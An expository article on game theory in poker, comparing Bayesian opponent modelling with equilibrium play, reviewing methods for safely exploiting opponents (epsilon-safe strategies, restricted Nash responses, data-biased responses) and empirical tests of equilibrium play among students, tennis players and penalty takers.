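Suppose a bookmaker tries to measure the probability of a call by offering the bettor half a chip every time the caller calls, and the caller knows about the offer. A called bluff now costs the bettor only half a chip. This makes bluffing more attractive, so the offer itself raises the equilibrium calling frequency from 2/3 to 4/5.

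Aumann and Dreze show that a bet can change how people play without changing the game's equilibria. In their example, two players each choose between two options. They get 1 each if both choose the first, 7 each if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. Both will probably choose the second. The bet then gives each player a bonus of 8 whenever the other chooses the first option. Neither player can affect their own bonus, so the equilibria stay the same. But the players now get 9 each if both choose the first option, compared with 7 each if both choose the second, and it's much less clear what they will do.

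Aumann and Dreze's solution uses only strategies the game already offers. They consider a player's preferences among lotteries in which each prize is either a fixed outcome or a turn at the game with a specified strategy. For instance, a bettor could compare getting 1.5 chips for certain with playing one hand and being committed to bluff if it's a losing hand.

The argument rests on two assumptions. The player's preferences must meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for consistent choice, and the player must prefer one lottery to another if it gives a better result whatever the adversary does. Together, these assumptions imply that there is a utility for each outcome and a probability for each of the adversary's strategies such that the player always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

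Suppose a bettor cares only about the average number of chips and is indifferent between receiving 1.6 chips and playing a hand while always bluffing. Always bluffing earns 2 − c, so this bettor is treating c as 0.4. The equilibrium mix, which chooses always bluffing with probability 1/3 and never bluffing with probability 2/3, earns 4/3 against any caller, so the bettor must value it at 4/3. Never bluffing must then be worth 1.2, which is what it earns against an opponent who calls 40% of the time.

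The proof doesn't require the adversary to play well. Aumann and Dreze suggest that a game is worth what the player can expect to earn by playing optimally given their beliefs, which for this bettor is 1.6 chips. By the player's own estimate, playing to one's beliefs therefore never earns less than the equilibrium guarantee, because the equilibrium strategy is one of the options.

However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the beliefs are accurate. A bettor with absurd ideas about the caller can satisfy both assumptions and lose money. Aumann and Dreze also concede that preferences among strategies are hard to observe, because limiting a player to two strategies to see which one they choose would change the game.

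### Kadane and Larkey against Harsanyi

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, took the Bayesian view that a player in a game faces the same problem as anyone else deciding under uncertainty. They held that the player should form probabilities for what the others will do and choose the action with the highest expected utility, without using equilibrium. Larrouy and Lecouteux (2017), in *Mindreading and Endogenous Beliefs in Games*, quote Kadane and Larkey's recommendation to look to fields such as cognitive psychology for those probabilities.

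They also wanted to drop the analysis of what each player thinks the other is thinking. This is defensible for a single hand, because the caller's opinion of the bettor matters only through its effect on whether the caller calls, and a good estimate of c already includes that effect.

On this view, the number of players and whether the game is zero-sum matter much less than they do in conventional game theory. For example, in the three-player game where the odd one out pays the others, a player who expects the other two to choose heads will also choose heads and break even, instead of tossing a coin and losing money on average.

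The economist John Harsanyi, who had himself brought subjective probability into game theory in the 1960s to deal with players who have incomplete information, replied in the same issue of *Management Science*. In *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, he objected that Kadane and Larkey were ignoring important information, since players may be rational and expect each other to be rational. A player who knows this should use it, he argued, and solution concepts such as Nash equilibrium are attempts to work out what it implies.

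In the one-bet game, a bettor can't consistently believe both that the caller is rational and able to work out the bettor's plan, and that the caller will call 40% of the time. A bettor who expects a 40% calling rate plans to bluff with every losing hand. The caller foresees this and calls every bet, so the estimate was wrong. If the bettor changes the estimate to 100% and plans never to bluff, the caller foresees that too and always folds. The only estimate consistent with such a capable caller is 2/3, combined with a plan in which one bet in four is a bluff.

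According to *Why you should minimax in two player zero sum games*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, this kind of argument assumes the player believes that the opponent will hold accurate beliefs and respond rationally to them no matter what the player does. A Bayesian with that belief will choose the equilibrium strategy because it has the highest expected payoff.

Harsanyi also thought that solution concepts were a useful guide to forming reasonable expectations about imperfect opponents. A bettor who knows only that a caller plays fairly well could start from an estimate of 2/3 and revise it as evidence comes in, which seems better than starting from an arbitrary number.

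Kadane and Larkey answer the main objection by arguing that a player needs evidence that the opponent is rational, and that rationality alone doesn't lead to equilibrium. According to Levi's summary of their position in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* (1998), whether the other players are rational, what they want and what they believe are empirical questions that no standard of Bayesian rationality settles in advance. Suppose the bettor expects the caller to fold, while the caller expects the bettor never to bluff. The bettor will bluff with every losing hand and the caller will fold to every bet. Both play a best response to their beliefs, yet the bettor averages 2 chips per hand instead of the 4/3 expected at equilibrium.

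Harsanyi's argument therefore requires players to be rational and also to predict each other correctly. Sugden (1991) identified a tension in the usual theory, which has a player assign probabilities to the opponent's actions, as if they were the weather, while also recognising that the opponent is reasoning in the same way.

Kadane and Larkey replied briefly to Harsanyi, who added a rejoinder. The debate continued in the journal the following year. Roth and Schoumaker (1983), in *Note—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, reconsidered the issues in light of some empirical results. *Note—Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior* discussed the exchange with bidding in mind and proposed models in which competitors respond partly to rational analysis and partly to other influences.

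Much of the disagreement was about what game theory is for. In *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts* (1983), Kadane and Larkey complained that researchers often confused prescriptions for behaviour with predictions of it. Advice to a bettor is a prescription, but it depends on a prediction of what the caller will do, and a theory of ideal play may predict real callers badly. Harsanyi could accept this, because he presented solution concepts as an account of rational play among people who expect each other to be rational. A bettor who has watched someone fold 60% of the time over thousands of hands isn't in that situation, and Harsanyi's argument gives them no reason not to bluff.

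Harsanyi disagreed with Kadane and Larkey about what rationality requires of a player who knows only that the opponent is rational. Larrouy and Lecouteux quote Harsanyi as saying that game theory should investigate how to choose subjective probabilities "in a rational manner". Kadane and Larkey required only that the player be consistent and use the available evidence. Aumann and Dreze, whose theorem also leaves the choice of beliefs open, made a criticism similar to Harsanyi's in a later paper.

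Kadane and Larkey have the better argument when a poker player has a record of the opponent's past hands. The record is evidence about how this person plays, whereas the assumption that they play rationally may be false. But Kadane and Larkey's approach doesn't explain where a player's beliefs come from, which is the hardest part. Bacharach and Hurley, whom Larrouy and Lecouteux also quote, called the lack of such an account "a grave lacuna", because in many games the right action follows trivially from those beliefs. In the one-bet game, a bettor who knows c can find the best response with a line of arithmetic, so most of the skill lies in estimating c.

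### Sklansky's principle

Poker players argue for studying the opponent with the "fundamental theorem of poker", from David Sklansky's *The Theory of Poker*. Under this principle, a player gains whenever an opponent plays a hand differently from how they would have played it if they could see the player's cards, and loses when the opponent plays it the same way.

For example, a hold'em player has a pair of nines, and the first three shared cards are an ace, a king and a ten, with the king and ten both diamonds. An opponent bets. Folding is sensible, because an opponent with an ace, a king or a ten would have a higher pair. But if the opponent had the eight and seven of diamonds, the nines were ahead and raising would have been right. By Sklansky's standard the fold was a mistake, even though it was the best decision on the information available. The principle gives players a reason to narrow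 down what an opponent could be holding, so that they make fewer such mistakes.

In the one-bet game, a caller who could see the bettor's cards would fold to every winning hand and call every bluff. That would limit the bettor to 1 chip per hand, so hiding the cards is worth at least 1/3 of a chip to a bettor who plays well. Seeing the caller's cards would not help the bettor, who already knows which hand would win at showdown but needs to know whether the caller will call.

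Sklansky has acknowledged this gap, and a reworded version of the principle compares a player's actions with what they would have done if they had known both the opponent's cards and strategy. The principle can also fail when more than two people are in the hand, because one opponent's correct decision can benefit the player at another opponent's expense.

Poker players call adjusting to an opponent's habits "exploitative play". The usual advice against a "calling station", someone who calls too much, is to stop bluffing and keep betting good hands. Against someone who folds too much, it is to bluff more. These are the two best responses from the one-bet game, and both leave the player exploitable in turn, as Kurganov warned.

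## The case for limited deviation from equilibrium

A bettor who bluffs with every losing hand because they believe the caller folds too often risks earning 1/3 of a chip per hand less than equilibrium guarantees. The bettor could instead bluff with half of the losing hands, for a smaller profit and a smaller risk. People who favour limited deviation first decide how much they are willing to lose if their opponent model is wrong, and then look for the most profitable strategy within that limit.

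### A limit on the worst case

McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, were concerned about opponents too complicated for any model, such as a program that also models its opponent. They called a strategy ε-safe if its exploitability is at most ε, meaning that its average payoff can't fall more than ε below the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. The player chooses the ε-safe strategy that earns the most against the opponent model.

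Let b again be the share of losing hands with which the bettor bluffs in the one-bet game. If b is above 1/3, the most damaging opponent calls every bet, and the bettor averages 1.5 − b/2 chips, which is (b − 1/3)/2 below the value of the game. With ε set to 0.1, the bettor can therefore bluff with up to 53% of losing hands. Against someone who calls 40% of the time, bluffing that often earns 1.41 chips per hand, 0.08 more than equilibrium play. In this game, each further 0.1 of risk adds another 0.08 of profit until the bettor is bluffing with every losing hand.

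A fixed limit can become expensive in a long match. An opponent who finds the right reply to a 0.1-safe strategy can take 100 chips over 1,000 hands. McCracken and Bowling's solution is to recalculate the limit after each round:

new ε = old ε + fresh allowance + (payoff − value of the game)

The payoff here is the average result of the player's mixed strategy against the action the opponent chose. The new allowance shrinks as the match goes on. In rock-paper-scissors, it is 1 chip for the first round, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on.

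The first limit is 1 chip, which is the most a player can lose in a round, so any strategy is allowed. Suppose the player always chooses paper. If the opponent plays scissors, the next limit is 1 + 1/2 − 1 = 0.5. If the opponent plays rock, it is 1 + 1/2 + 1 = 2.5. The player can therefore use a model more freely while it works, but has to move back towards the uniform strategy if it fails.

The fresh allowances add up to about 7.5 chips over 1,000 rounds, which is the most the player can lose on average over the whole match. The average loss per round shrinks towards zero as the match gets longer, but it doesn't reach zero in any match of fixed length.

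McCracken and Bowling tested this rule on 24 programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition. They added it to each program in turn and played 1,000-round matches against the rest of the field. Fifteen of the programs scored significantly more in total, and none scored significantly less. One of them, RussRocker4, had been losing to the champion, Iocaine Powder, by an average of 519 points. With the rule it lost by 14, and its 992-point margin over the weakest program did not change.

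Iocaine Powder gained nothing from the rule because it already predicted its opponents well. McCracken and Bowling compare the rule to insurance because it gives up a little when the model is right and prevents large losses when it is wrong. In matches that a program had already been winning, the rule reduced the margin by about 4.5 points on average, though some reductions were much larger. One program's average win over the weakest opponent fell from 803 points to 279.

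### Restricted Nash responses

Finding the best ε-safe strategy directly was impractical in a game as large as poker. Johanson and colleagues found that they could get such strategies by solving a slightly different game. At the start of each hand in this game, a hidden chance event forces the opponent to follow the model with probability p. Otherwise the opponent plays freely and tries to win as much as possible. The player's equilibrium strategy in this game is called a restricted Nash response. When p is 0 it is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and when p is 1 it is a best response to the model.

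Suppose the modelled opponent in the one-bet game calls 40% of bets. The bettor cares about the overall calling rate, which combines the modelled opponent's rate with the free opponent's.

| p | Free opponent's calling rate | Overall calling rate | Share of losing hands the bettor bluffs with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 67% | 1/3 |
| 0.25 | 76% | 67% | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 93% | 67% | 1/3 |
| 0.75 | 100% | 55% | All |
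| 1 | – | 40% | All |

While p is below 5/9, the free opponent can offset the model's low calling rate by calling more often, which keeps the overall rate at 2/3 and the bettor at equilibrium. Once p passes 5/9, even a free opponent who calls every bet can't bring the rate up to 2/3, so the bettor bluffs with every losing hand. The threshold is the same for a Bayesian bettor who is unsure whether the opponent calls 40% of bets or all of them. The intermediate bluffing frequencies are also restricted Nash responses only when p is exactly 5/9.

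Johanson and colleagues proved that a restricted Nash response earns at least as much against the model as any other strategy that is no more exploitable. If its exploitability is ε, its average payoff in the altered game is

p × (payoff against the model) + (1 − p) × (value of the game − ε)

because the free opponent does as much damage as possible. A strategy that was no more exploitable but earned more against the model would also earn more in the altered game. That can't happen, because the restricted Nash response is already a best response there.

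The one-bet game has a single threshold, but a full game of poker has many decisions, which switch from equilibrium to exploitation at different values of p. The most favourable deviations come first, so a player can gain a large share of the profit by taking a small risk. Johanson and colleagues found this pattern in hold'em, where they could make a strategy much less exploitable while giving up little of its profit against the model.

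They then built restricted responses to seven programs, choosing p each time to keep exploitability close to 10 big blinds per 100 hands. The restricted response to A60 beat it by 58 big blinds per 100 hands, compared with 217 for the best response and 9.3 for the near-equilibrium program. Its worst loss to any other program was 4.5, compared with 70 for the best response. Averaged over all eight opponents, it won 7.8 big blinds per 100 hands, while the near-equilibrium program won 5.6 and the best response to A60 lost 14.

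Restricted responses were also less affected by a slightly wrong model. Two of the test programs, S1239 and S1399, differed only in how long the equilibrium calculation had run. A best response built for S1239 beat it by 10.6 big blinds per 100 hands, but one built for S1399 beat S1239 by only 7.5. Restricted responses built for S1239 and S1399 beat S1239 by 11.1 and 10.5, respectively.

### Trusting the model only where there is data

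A restricted Nash response gives the opponent model the same weight in every situation. But someone who has watched an opponent for a few thousand hands will have seen hundreds of opening bets and perhaps only two raises on the last card after a particular sequence of betting. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) showed how much this equal weighting can weaken the response. The test opponent was an overly aggressive program, based on one called Orange, that could lose at most 2.8 big blinds per 100 hands to strategies using the same simplified version of hold'em.

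With a model built from a million observed games, raising p kept increasing profit against the model but eventually reduced profit against the real opponent. With fewer than 100,000 games, raising p made the response more exploitable and less profitable.

The source of the games mattered too. A million games in which the opponent program played itself were useless, because many situations never arose and the model predicted a call in those by default. Johanson and Bowling got good results only from games against a program that called or raised at random and never folded, which forced the opponent into unusual situations.

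Their remedy, the data-biased response, sets p separately at each decision point according to the number of times n that the opponent has acted there. One version uses

p = n / (s + n)

where s is a constant that controls how quickly trust builds up. At a decision point with no observations, p is 0 and the opponent plays freely, so the player assumes the worst there instead of guessing. In the one-bet game with s set to 20, a bettor who keeps seeing the opponent call 40% of bets would stay at equilibrium for the first 25 bets and then start bluffing with every losing hand.

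In hold'em, a version in which p rose steadily over the first ten observations was useful with any amount of data. With 100 or 1,000 observed games it gained very little, but it also became only slightly more exploitable, except at the highest setting. It even made a profit using data from games the opponent had played against itself. A version that gave full weight to a single observation still relied too heavily on the model.

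The formula also bears on where a player's initial beliefs should come from, a question Kadane and Larkey left open. Suppose that a player's initial beliefs at each decision point may carry no more weight than s imaginary observations, and that there is no good reason to prefer one set of such beliefs to another. Johanson and Bowling proved that the data-biased response has the best worst case across all these sets. A player who allowed only one set of initial beliefs would be an ordinary Bayesian, and one who allowed every possible set would play the equilibrium.

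### Risking only what the opponent has given away

All of these methods accept some risk of earning less than the value of the game. Ganzfried and Sandholm at first conjectured that exploitation always carries this risk, but in 2015 they showed that it doesn't. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes how a player can keep a running total of the opponent's gifts and deviate from equilibrium only when the total covers the most that the deviation could lose. Even if the opponent makes the most damaging reply, the player still averages at least the value of the game over the match.

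Under Ganzfried and Sandholm's condition, safe exploitation requires an opponent who gives gifts, meaning that the opponent's strategy is not a best response to some equilibrium strategy of the player. The opponent then earns less against that equilibrium strategy than they could have, and in a zero-sum game the player receives the difference.

Rock-paper-scissors fails this test. Every strategy averages zero against the only equilibrium strategy, so every strategy is a best response to it and there are no gifts. The first time a uniform player leans towards paper to exploit someone who always plays rock, the opponent might switch to scissors, and the player has no gains from earlier gifts to cover the loss. Winnings from luck don't count, because a player who risked them after good luck would have equally bad luck in other matches, and the average across all matches would be below zero.

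Adding one bad option to rock-paper-scissors makes a safe deviation from equilibrium possible. Suppose the players can also choose "nothing", which loses 1 chip to rock, paper or scissors. An opponent who chooses it once gives a gift of 1 chip to a player who is randomising equally among the other three. That player can then play paper with certainty for one round, which risks exactly the 1 chip gained.

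In the one-bet game, calling at the wrong frequency is not a gift, because it loses nothing extra to an equilibrium bettor. The bettor therefore can't safely exploit someone who calls 40% of bets. The caller is in a better position, because a bettor who checks half of their winning hands, or one in four of all hands, gives an equilibrium caller an average gift of 1/6 of a chip per hand. Always calling costs the caller at most 1/6 of a chip per hand, when the bettor never bluffs, so the average gift from one hand covers one hand of always calling. Always folding can cost 2/3 of a chip per hand, so covering one hand of it takes the gifts from four hands.

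Always calling is worthwhile against the bettor who bets half of all hands, because that bettor then loses a further 1/6 of a chip per hand.

The player doesn't know the opponent's strategy and has to estimate the gifts from individual hands. The rule that Jeary and Turrini describe does this cautiously, by assuming after each hand that the opponent would have played as damagingly as possible in every situation that didn't come up. When a caller at equilibrium sees the bettor check a winning hand, the rule counts a gift of 1/3 of a chip. This averages 1/12 of a chip per hand, half of what the bettor really gives away. The caller would need two typical hands to collect enough gifts for one hand of always calling.

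This method of counting also requires the player to see the opponent's cards at the end of every hand, but in poker a fold usually prevents this. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* addresses this problem by using a fixed allowance instead, which applies even to strategies that the player tries only to gather information.

### Checking the finished strategy

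Most earlier methods get their safety from the way they build the response. For example, *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* describes an algorithm that works with a set of possible opponent strategies and keeps its average payoff above the guaranteed level with high probability, since the set very probably contains the true strategy. Li and Huang's *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, from July 2026, instead measures the risk of each finished strategy before playing it. Their program repeats four steps:

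1. Count how often the opponent takes each action in each type of situation, and calculate a confidence interval for the true frequency. The program treats an action as biased only if the whole interval lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. Against an opponent with a fixed strategy, the chance of wrongly finding any bias during the whole match is at most 5%.
2. Build an opponent model from the smallest bias that fits the interval. If equilibrium play folds 10% of the time and the interval runs from 25% to 45%, the model adds 15 percentage points to the folding frequency.
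3. Compute a restricted response to this model, starting from the value of p already in use.
4. Calculate exactly how much the complete strategy would lose to its worst possible opponent. If the loss is within a chosen budget, the program can play the strategy and try a higher p. Otherwise it tries a lower p.

The last step doesn't use the opponent model, so a wrong model can't make the program exceed its budget, though it can still make the program choose an unprofitable strategy.

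Li and Huang tested the program at Leduc hold'em, the six-card game, against 24 scripted opponents. Twelve played the equilibrium except for one or two glaring mistakes, such as folding an unbeatable hand. The other twelve deviated slightly at every decision. Each match lasted 800 hands, with an ante of 1 chip and a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. The table shows average profit above the value of the game. It covers only the last fifth of each match, when each method had collected most of its data.

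| Method | Profit, chips per hand | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| All-or-nothing rule | 0.034 | Not measured |
| Best response to the model in half of hands, equilibrium in the rest | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Li and Huang's program | 0.209 | 0.150 |

The all-or-nothing rule plays the equilibrium, tests a suspected weakness in about one hand in ten, and switches to a full best response once the tests have proved profitable. Li and Huang's program earned 6.2 times as much as this rule, which lost money to three opponents because it kept paying for inconclusive tests.

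The advantage over a fixed p is smaller. Keeping p at 0.5 throughout earned almost as much and stayed within the budget, although that method does not enforce the limit. In a smaller test with p fixed at 0.7, exploitability reached 0.248.

Alternating at random between a best response and equilibrium play was slightly more profitable than Li and Huang's program but more than 13 times as exploitable. When an opponent is close to equilibrium, most decisions are between options of nearly equal value, and a best response always picks the same one. The one-bet game has the same problem on a smaller scale. Against someone who calls 66% of bets instead of 67%, always bluffing gains less than 0.01 chips per hand over equilibrium and risks 1/3 of a chip.

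A restricted response avoids most of these poor trade-offs. In the most striking case, Li and Huang gave the program an exact model of an opponent who called far too much. With p at 0.5, the program made 46% of a best response's profit with 6% of its exploitability. In the one-bet game, making 46% of the possible profit from an opponent who calls 40% of the time means accepting 46% of the possible risk. But the program had much less to gain from other opponents in Leduc, and almost nothing within the budget from the one with the mildest bias.

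Li and Huang also tested the program against opponents designed to exploit it. One recalculated its best response whenever the program changed strategy. With the budget, the program's average loss to this opponent never exceeded 0.063 chips on any hand; without the budget, it lost 1.79 chips per hand. Another opponent played as if it had a bias, then took advantage when the program tried to exploit that bias. The program lost 0.009 chips per hand to this opponent with the budget and 1.25 without it. The program stayed within its stated limit in all 36,000 hands that Li and Huang checked across three games.

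The method is so far limited to small games. In Leduc hold'em, the program can calculate a strategy's exact worst case in about 3 milliseconds, but Li and Huang leave full-sized poker for future work.

Confirming a bias is also slow. By one estimate, it takes about 1,000 observations of one type of situation to establish that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10%. A match of 800 hands supplied between 40 and 155 such observations. Using a slightly different statistical test, the program found something to exploit in only one of the twelve mildly biased opponents after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000.

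Large mistakes can also go unnoticed if they are rare. In a ten-card version of Leduc, three opponents made blunders worth at least 1.3 chips per hand to a best response. The program earned nothing from them in 800 hands because the situation in which they blundered came up too rarely.

Scripted opponents may also be easier to exploit than real ones. For Liar's Dice, a bluffing game with hidden dice, Li and Huang instead used twelve programs that they had stopped partway through learning the equilibrium. Their method made a profit against eleven, but the average gain was only 0.0065 chips per hand.

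### Approximate equilibria and larger games

Ganzfried and Sandholm's method needs an exact equilibrium strategy, which isn't available for no-limit hold'em. Jeary and Turrini adapt it by replacing the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of the player's starting strategy. Anything the player wins above that level then counts as a gift from the opponent.

A bettor in the one-bet game who starts by bluffing with half of the losing hands, slightly more than at equilibrium, has a worst-case payoff of 1.25 chips per hand. Against someone who calls 40% of bets, this bettor averages 1.4 chips, 0.15 above the worst case. Switching to always bluffing risks falling 0.25 below the original worst case on each hand, so the surplus from two hands at the original bluffing rate more than covers one hand of always bluffing. By Ganzfried and Sandholm's standard, the same caller has given nothing away.

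A worse starting strategy therefore makes more exploitation count as safe, because it guarantees less to begin with. This standard of safety is reasonable when the starting strategy is close to equilibrium, but it means very little for the no-limit programs that Lisý and Bowling tested, which could already lose more than four times as much as a player who folds every hand.

*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also starts from the fact that limits on computation can leave a program exploitable even when it isn't exploiting anyone. Its standard, adaptation safety, takes account of this.

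Programs for large games usually search during the hand, solving the part of the game that remains. Jeary and Turrini describe an algorithm, Safe Exploitation Search, that looks for ways to exploit the opponent in this part while limiting the risk to the whole strategy. The limit depends on estimates of how likely the opponent was to reach this point with each possible hand, and poor estimates weaken it. Ge and colleagues object that such methods may not always be safe or even increase profit.

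A search that stops partway through the hand can also leave out mistakes the opponent would make later, because the program's estimates of what the rest of the hand is worth normally assume that both players will play well from there on. If an opponent plays the early rounds well but folds too often to a bet on the last card, a search that stops before that card would not count the extra profit from staying in with a weak hand and bluffing at the end.

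One remedy is to let each player choose from several complete strategies at the stopping point, with a table of payoffs for each combination, and to replace the opponent's strategies with the model. In tests on poker and Battleship, this more than doubled the profit from opponents whose mistakes came after the stopping point. The restricted Nash response still controls the risk, because the program also allows for an opponent who doesn't follow the model.

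Games with more than two players have no value of the game on which to base a limit on deviation. Jeary and Turrini suggest that their method could still apply, since a starting strategy has a worst-case payoff in any game. In Ganzfried's *Safe Equilibrium* (2022), a player instead assumes that each opponent plays rationally with a stated probability and could do anything otherwise. In a two-player zero-sum game, this assumption leads to ordinary equilibrium play, because a rational opponent already does as much damage as possible.

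### Objections from both sides

Limiting deviation from equilibrium can give up profit. The restricted response to A60 earned about a quarter of what the best response did, and Li and Huang's program earned 18% of what was available in Leduc. In their 5,000-hand matches, the all-or-nothing rule had a higher average profit than the limited program because it switched to a full best response against one opponent and won 0.65 chips per hand, while the limited program won 0.20 from the same opponent.

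The Bayesian can add that the worst case is usually far-fetched. Choosing a restricted response with p at 0.5 is like believing there is an even chance that the opponent knows the player's exact strategy and has the perfect reply to it. Few poker players meet such an opponent. A bettor who thinks the caller may catch on already accounts for that in their beliefs and needs no separate rule.

This objection is sound when the model is accurate, but a model built from limited data often isn't. Johanson and Bowling's best responses to their models earned less against the real opponent than more cautious responses did. When McCracken and Bowling limited RussRocker4's risk, its total score rose by more than 70%. In both cases, the limit increased profit because the unrestricted program had relied too heavily on its model. A Bayesian with well-judged uncertainty would have avoided the same losses,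 but judging uncertainty well over thousands of decision points is much harder than calculating a limit on the worst case.

An equilibrium player will object that any allowance above zero gives up the full guarantee. A budget of 0.15 chips per hand permits an average loss of 120 chips over 800 hands, and the opponent might find a way to collect it. Staying within the budget doesn't ensure a profit either. Li and Huang's program lost about 0.002 chips per hand to two of the mildly biased opponents in its 5,000-hand matches.

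Ganzfried and Sandholm's method answers this objection, but only by leaving many of the most common biases unexploited. In the one-bet game, a bettor who follows it can never profit from an opponent who calls too much or too little. A player who wants to exploit such habits has to accept some risk of doing worse than equilibrium play guarantees.

The theory doesn't determine how large the budget should be. When Li and Huang doubled it from 0.15 to 0.30 chips per hand in a test on six opponents, the average profit rose from 0.160 to 0.234 and the highest exploitability rose from 0.150 to 0.254. Whether that is a good trade depends on how likely the opponent is to notice the change and work out a reply.

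## Are human players biased enough to exploit?

Li and Huang's program did well against scripted opponents that made glaring mistakes, but earned almost nothing from some that strayed only slightly from equilibrium. How much opponent modelling can earn from people therefore depends on how close they play to equilibrium. If they stay close, a player gives up almost nothing by playing the equilibrium strategy instead of modelling them.

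The evidence is mixed. Students in laboratory games play far from equilibrium. Professional athletes come much closer, though studies with larger data sets have found biases in their play too.

### Two signs of equilibrium play

Researchers can't see the probabilities behind a player's choices, so they look for two consequences of equilibrium play. One is that when a player mixes two actions, both must succeed equally often, because otherwise the player would do better to use the more successful one.

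In 2001, Walker and Wooders, in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, applied this idea to tennis. The server aims to the receiver's left or right, and the receiver guesses which side to guard. They illustrate the game with invented but realistic chances of the server winning the point:

| Serve | Receiver guards left | Receiver guards right |
|---|---|---|
| To the left | 58% | 79% |
| To the right | 73% | 49% |

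At equilibrium, the receiver guards the left two-thirds of the time, and the server wins 65% of points with either serve. If the receiver guarded each side half the time, the server would win 68.5% of points when serving left and 61% when serving right. Unequal success rates are therefore a sign that the receiver is exploitable. The server's own mix of serves could still be wrong when the rates are equal. Checking it would require knowing which side the receiver guarded, which nobody can observe reliably.

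Observed success rates differ a little by luck even when the true rates are equal, so researchers calculate how often luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. By convention, they reject equality if that probability is below 5%. At the 1995 US Open, Pete Sampras served to Andre Agassi from the right side of the court and won 20 of 33 points with serves to the left and 22 of 26 with serves to the right. Luck would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time, so this case fails the test, as would one in twenty cases in which the true rates were equal.

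The other consequence is serial independence, which means that earlier choices don't help predict the next one. The usual test counts runs, which are unbroken strings of the same choice, so left, left, right, left has three. In a 1987 match, Stefan Edberg served 47 times to the left and 22 times to the right from one side of the court. Shuffling those serves at random would give about 31 runs on average, but Edberg produced 40. Chance alone would give that many less than 1% of the time, so Edberg was switching sides too often.

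### Students in the laboratory

Barry O'Neill designed a card game in 1987 to give equilibrium theory a fair test. Two players each choose an ace, a two, a three or a joker at the same time. The first player wins if both choose the joker or if they choose two different cards that aren't jokers. Otherwise the second player wins. At equilibrium, each player chooses the joker 40% of the time and each of the other three cards 20% of the time, and the first player wins 40% of rounds. Twenty-five pairs of people played 105 rounds each, for five cents a round.

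The averages were close to equilibrium. Walker and Wooders's figures for each subject imply that first players chose the joker 36% of the time and second players 43%. But individual rates ranged from 16% to 72%. Ten of the 50 subjects failed the test of equal success rates, when two or three would be expected to fail by chance. Fifteen failed the runs test, 13 of them because they switched too often.

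Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, had already reanalysed the same data and found less support for equilibrium play than O'Neill had reported. Several players' choices depended on their opponents' earlier choices, which Brown and Rosenthal took as a sign that the players didn't expect equilibrium play from their opponents. They found no evidence that the players moved towards equilibrium with experience.

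Switching too often is one of the best-established human biases. Walker and Wooders describe the experimental evidence for it as overwhelming. *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure* suggests that people do this because they naturally use their memory of recent choices to look for regularities, and that memory then influences their next choice. Someone trying to be unpredictable would do better to forget their last few choices.

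People also react to winning and losing. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, had 360 students play 300 rounds each in groups of six, with new random pairings every round. They discarded one group whose members seldom changed their choice. The others played rock 36% of the time, paper 33% and scissors 32%, which is very close to uniform. But after a win, players tended to repeat their choice. After a loss, they tended to switch to whatever would have beaten the opponent's last choice, except in the groups where a win paid barely more than a tie. For example, someone who lost with rock against paper was most likely to play scissors next.

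Wang and colleagues also show that these habits make whole groups drift slowly from slightly too much rock to slightly too much paper, then to slightly too much scissors, and back to rock. A full cycle took 30 to 60 rounds on average, and the drift was at least as fast in the second half of the experiment as in the first.

### Professional athletes

Students have little practice at these games and little money at stake. Walker and Wooders therefore studied ten matches between top male tennis players, almost all finals of major tournaments. They divided the points in each match into four groups, according to who was serving and from which side of the court. Only one of the 40 groups (Sampras serving to Agassi) failed the test of equal success rates, while chance alone would produce two failures on average. They also found nothing unusual when they tested all 40 groups together.

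The order of the serves fit equilibrium less well. Five of the 40 sets failed the runs test, and a combined test rejected serial independence. The professionals tended to switch too often, as the students did, but to a lesser degree.

Studies of penalty kicks in football gave similar results. The kicker and the goalkeeper choose a side at almost the same moment, which makes a penalty a simple game of hidden choices. Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose (2002) examined 459 kicks from the French and Italian leagues and found that they fitted the general predictions of equilibrium play, such as that kickers aim at the centre more often than goalkeepers stay there. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, found equal success rates across each player's choices and no pattern in their order.

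However, many of these samples were too small to rule out a useful bias. Palacios-Huerta's 1,417 kicks involved 22 kickers, and a player needed only 30 kicks to be included. If a kicker took 15 kicks to each side, with true scoring rates of 90% on one and 70% on the other, the standard test would detect the difference only about 28% of the time. Pooling the players' data helps, but kickers rarely face the same goalkeeper twice, and the right mix of sides depends on both players.

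The tennis study had the same problem to a lesser degree. Walker and Wooders calculated that if every receiver had guarded each side half the time, their combined test would have detected this mistake only 58% of the time. In their example, though, a server could exploit it by always serving left.

Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, used nearly 500,000 tennis serves from over 3,000 matches, recorded by the ball-tracking cameras at major tournaments. They tested whether servers win equally often serving left and right. The old test wrongly rejects equality when it combines thousands of short sequences, so they developed a new one. In simulations of 7,000 sets of 30 serves, receivers guarded the left on 65% of serves instead of the equilibrium 66.7%, and the new test detected the difference 85% of the time.

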